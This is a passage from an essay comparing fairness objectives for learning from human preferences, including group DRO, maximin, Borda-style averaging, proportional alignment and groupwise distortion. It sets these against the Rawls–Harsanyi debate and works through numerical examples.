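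A group left off the list can fare worse than if there were no list. Suppose 60% of raters belong to group M, 20% to group N, and 20% to a third group that chooses A with probability 0.85. Ordinary training gives s = 0.75. If the developer forgets to list group N, group DRO gives s = 0.85. Adding a group that contains everyone brings s back to 0.75. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, suggest including such a group so that every user belongs to at least one listed group.

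The mathematics doesn't determine which other groups belong on the list. In an experiment on coffee preferences, Brodkey and colleagues set aside a tenth of the data, looked at it, and then used their judgment to choose groups such as age and expertise. This was sensible, but another team could reasonably have chosen other groups.

### Priority for the worst-off

The best-known philosophical case for maximin comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the basic institutions of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position. They would have no evidence for assigning probabilities to these positions, so Rawls argued they should judge each arrangement by how its worst-off members fare. He thought this choice would be easier to justify to their descendants, and that sacrificing the worst-off for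 a greater total benefit would treat them merely as means.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, kept the veil of ignorance but changed the decision rule. If people assume they are equally likely to end up in any position and maximise their expected utility, they choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. Harsanyi mainly objected that maximin gives the worst-off absolute priority, however little they gain and however much everyone else loses. In one of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, but under maximin the doctor treats the other, who has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug.

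Group DRO has the same property. When group N makes up 20% of raters, moving from ordinary training to a tie raises group M's total loss by about 2.4 units for every unit it removes from group N's. When group N makes up 1%, the increase is about 33 units. The objective favours the tie however small group N's share is.

Harsanyi also argued that nobody can avoid probabilities, because a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst position were nearly certain. For group DRO, the implied probability on the example pair is group N's weight, 57%. This is less extreme than the near-certainty Harsanyi described because the model can compromise between the groups.

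Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic institutions of a society and not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answered that a country allocating medical care among hundreds of thousands of people faces the same choice as the doctor. I think Harsanyi is right about scale, but Rawls's restriction still matters for machine learning, because a group with a high loss may not be disadvantaged in any other way. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's customers are poorer students who want to read about Pell Grants, and the other 20% are well-off students who would rather not. The well-off students would have the higher loss under ordinary training, so group DRO would move the model towards them. *Towards Just AI Systems* makes the general point that maximin within one algorithm can lower the floor for society as a whole.

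Decision theory alone probably can't settle the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces it to the different moral ideals they model, autonomy and reciprocity for Rawls and impersonality for Harsanyi. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the argument for maximin unconvincing, but adds that the sum of utilities is only one of many functions that morality might require us to maximise.

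### Levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) criticise fairness measures that require equal performance across groups. A developer can satisfy such a measure by making a system worse for the people it served well, without helping anyone else. Philosophers call this levelling down. Suppose a cancer screening system finds 90% of tumours in one group and 70% in another, and nobody knows how to improve the second figure. The only way to equalise the rates is to miss 20 more tumours per 100 in the first group.

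Maximin does not require lowering the first rate, because doing so does nothing for the worst-off group. But it ranks the two systems equally, since both have a minimum of 70%. Rawls's stricter version breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off, which keeps the better system. A defender of equal performance could reply that unequal service is itself an injury, for example because it stigmatises people. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider justifications of this kind, but conclude that researchers in the field don't do the measurement and analysis needed to support them.

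Group DRO can still level down if the loss measures what people want poorly. With the careful and careless raters, it moved the model away from an answer that both groups preferred. With groups M and N, a tie does benefit group N, so Harsanyi's objection applies but the levelling-down objection does not.

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend "levelling up", in which the developer sets a minimum standard for every group. In preference learning, this could mean minimising the average loss subject to a ceiling on each group's loss. A ceiling of 0.9 gives s = 0.64 on the example pair. No model can meet a ceiling below 0.69, and as the ceiling approaches 0.69, the result approaches that of group DRO. The developer has to defend the chosen ceiling, which may be easier than defending absolute priority.

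### Averaging also takes sides

A good defence of worst-case objectives is that ordinary training is not neutral either. It gives weight to whoever supplies the labels, so recruitment already determines which populations count, and it combines their preferences by a particular voting rule.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this rule, which ranks answers by their average win rate, is equivalent to the Borda count, in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank lower. If raters always choose the answer they prefer, an answer's win rate is its average percentile in their personal rankings. A person's favourite answer therefore gets the same credit whether they prefer it to the next one slightly or strongly.

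*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* illustrates the consequences with an example in which three equally large groups compare short, medium and long summaries. Each number in the first three rows is one group's reward.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
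| Average win rate, Bradley–Terry raters | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Average win rate, raters who never slip | 42% | 67% | 42% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward and the highest win rate. Their lead grows as raters become more consistent, because it is harder to infer from consistent choices how strongly anyone feels. Ordinary training therefore favours people with mild preferences for a compromise over people with strong needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, since catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

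The ranking also depends on the mixture of alternatives the developer includes. In another example from the same paper as the summaries, one group gives three answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group gives them rewards of 3, 9 and 4. Raising the third answer's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% moves the top rank from the second answer to the first, although no preference has changed. The researchers also estimated rewards for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and found that changing the mixture of alternatives could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top answer on 136.

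If the reward model is not flexible enough, pooled training can even contradict a preference that every voter shares. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) constructs a case with two blocs of voters, one with two thirds of the votes. The blocs agree about only one pair of answers, and those two answers are nearly identical. The model fits the disputed pairs best by ranking the agreed pair in the wrong order. This can happen with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. Hollender and Kraiczy think of the voters as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because large numbers of people rarely agree unanimously.

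Averaging rewards, rather than labels, has a better claim to neutrality. The arbitrary choice of where to set zero on each group's reward scale can change which group has the lowest reward, but not which answer has the highest average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages are unaffected by this choice, which rules out maximin and Nash welfare. Harsanyi conceded that maximin is useful in fields such as optimal taxation because it relies less on detailed comparisons between people's utilities, but with preference data, averaging seems to have the practical advantage.

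The proof does not determine the weights, however. The paper gives everyone equal weight as the natural choice, but acknowledges that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

### What the alternatives need to know about raters

Several objectives lie between a plain average and absolute priority for one group, and each depends on different information.

| Objective | What the developer needs | Main assumption about raters |
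|---|---|---|
| Mixture of average and worst-group loss | A group tag on every record | The listed groups are the ones that matter |
| Population-proportional alignment | The share preferring each answer to each other answer | Everyone has a fixed ranking and never slips |
| Risk-adjusted or Nash welfare | Two comparisons from each rater | Different people's rewards share a zero and a scale |
| Distributional preference learning | Pooled labels | People's rewards for different answers vary independently |
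| DPO corrected for disagreement | Pairs of labels from the same person | A simple approximation captures the disagreement |
| DPO on unanimous labels | A label from every type of rater on every comparison | The developer knows all the types |

The mixture of losses still needs a list of groups, but it answers Harsanyi's objection most directly because it limits how much weight a group can get. If a quarter of the objective is placed on the worst-off group, a group with 1% of the population can get at most about 26% of the weight.

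Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, do without a list. They define a group as everyone with the same favourite answer, and want the model to write each answer about as often as people rank it first. Pooled comparisons can't reveal these shares exactly, but they do limit them. If only 24% of raters prefer B to A, at most 24% can have B as their favourite. For each answer i, the upper limit is

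uᵢ = the lowest share that prefers answer i to any other answer,

and the model writes answer i with probability uᵢ divided by the sum of all the limits.

For the summaries, if raters never make mistakes, the limits are 1/3 for short, 2/3 for medium and 1/3 for long. The model therefore writes medium summaries half the time, and short and long summaries a quarter of the time each. Each group's true share is one third, so the first two groups get three quarters of their proportional share.

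On the example pair, the model writes A 76% of the time and B 24% of the time, even if everyone prefers A and the 24% of choices for B are mistakes. The method also removes the need to list groups, but its output depends on which answers the developer lists. Suppose raters always choose their favourite, 76% of them want A, and the developer adds a near-copy of B. Both versions of B then have a limit of 0.24, and together they make up 39% of the output instead of 24%.

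Kim, Zhang and colleagues add a setting that moves the model gradually from proportionality towards the majority's choice. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Ordinary reward training beat a random choice of film 78% of the time but ignored some groups completely. The proportional version won 60% of the time, and every group got at least 49% of its proportional share. It also greatly reduced what a group could gain by misreporting its preferences. The results for language models were weaker. With ten possible answers about favourite colours, the worst-served group got only 9% of its share, though under DPO the worst-served group got almost nothing.

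Nash welfare and risk-adjusted welfare look at how rewards are spread across people. Ge and colleagues define the risk-adjusted version as the mean reward minus α times the standard deviation, and show how to approximate Nash welfare, the average logarithm of the reward, from similar summary statistics. Both are sensitive to the zero point:

- If we add 1 to every reward in the summary table, Nash welfare favours medium summaries, because 2 × 2 × 2 is more than 1 × 5 × 1. If we add 10, it favours short or long ones.
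- Risk-adjusted welfare favours medium summaries once α exceeds 0.18. If each person's favourite has a reward of zero instead, α has to exceed 1.17.

Ge and colleagues avoid the ambiguity because their weighted sum of features has no constant term. Leaving out the constant is a convenient assumption, but comparisons can't confirm it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of rewards for each answer from pooled labels alone. They tested it on Anthropic HH, where raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. One version of their method, which penalised answers with uncertain rewards, reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. In effect, the penalty gave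 the harmlessness labels a partial veto, which most people would welcome here. But to estimate the ranges, the method assumes that a person's rewards for two answers are unrelated. That is implausible for groups M and N, whose members tend to like one answer and dislike the other.

Methods that use rater identity need fewer assumptions but more data. With pairs of labels from the same person, a developer can estimate how much reward gaps vary between people and correct DPO for it. With a label from every type of rater on each comparison, the developer can recover the average reward from the unanimous records alone. If type u has a reward gap of dᵤ in favour of A, the odds that a unanimous record favours A are

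∏ σ(dᵤ) / ∏ σ(−dᵤ) = exp(Σ dᵤ).

For one rater from group M and one from group N, the chance that both choose A is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the chance that both choose B is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The odds that they agree on A rather than B are therefore 2.25. The logarithm of these odds is 0.81, which is exactly the sum of the two groups' gaps. Averaging the gaps gives s = 0.60.

Although the method is meant to respect disagreement, it discards the other 74% of these records, all of which contain a disagreement. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that with more than three types, any loss of this form that reliably finds the best model must discard all such records. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which uses all the data but takes more computation. In a test with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length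 texts, training on unanimous labels raised DPO's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%.

### Who gains and who loses?

Brodkey and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that pooled training leaves some people worse off, because they measured welfare with people's own ratings. In the Great American Coffee Taste Test, 3,369 people rated four coffees. The researchers turned each training participant's ratings into a single comparison, trained several methods on the results, and scored them on other participants' ratings. They used six overlapping groups, including one that contained everyone.

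Their measure, distortion, is the welfare a group would get from its best fixed mixture of options divided by the welfare it actually gets. A value of 1.28 means the best mixture would give the group 28% more welfare. In the second study in the table, a language model played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?"

| Method | Worst group's distortion, coffee | Worst group's distortion, answers |
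|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning, which adapts to a user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same algorithm with one mixture for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, which seeks a mixture that no other mixture beats | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| An even mixture of all options | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Both methods that learned one coffee mixture for everyone produced higher average welfare than an even mixture, but lower welfare for several subgroups. The worst-off group would have done better if the developer had ignored the comparisons. The even mixture did badly in the second study partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

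Groupwise learning does not give one group priority over another. It compares each group with its own best mixture, and can satisfy several groups at once because different users get different mixtures. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and c measures how consistently raters choose, every group's distortion eventually falls to at most

(c/2) · (e^c + 1)/(e^c − 1),

which is 1.08 when c is 1 and 2.07 when c is 4. The number of groups hardly affects how much data this takes, but their size does. A group with 1% of users needs about 20 times as many users in the whole sample as a group with 20%. Like naming the group in the prompt, the method helps only users who disclose their groups.

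There is less evidence from real people about maximin training itself, because the users in the autocomplete study all wanted the same thing and the raters in the MaxMin-RLHF tests were simulated.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove more generally that, in their version of maximin training, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal distribution of answers is most spread out. Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often and β is 1. Group M's ideal model then writes A 90% of the time, and group N's writes B 80% of the time. A group that chooses A 60% of the time has a more evenly spread ideal distribution than either, so it would get priority, whether its members are nearly indifferent or careless.

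If two groups' distributions are almost equally spread out, it takes a lot of data to tell which group has the lower reward. Mukherjee and colleagues measure spread by entropy, and their bound on the extra samples that maximin needs grows with the fourth power of 1/gap, where the gap is the difference in entropy between the groups. Halving the gap multiplies the bound by 16, so with a modest dataset, which group is favoured could depend on sampling error.
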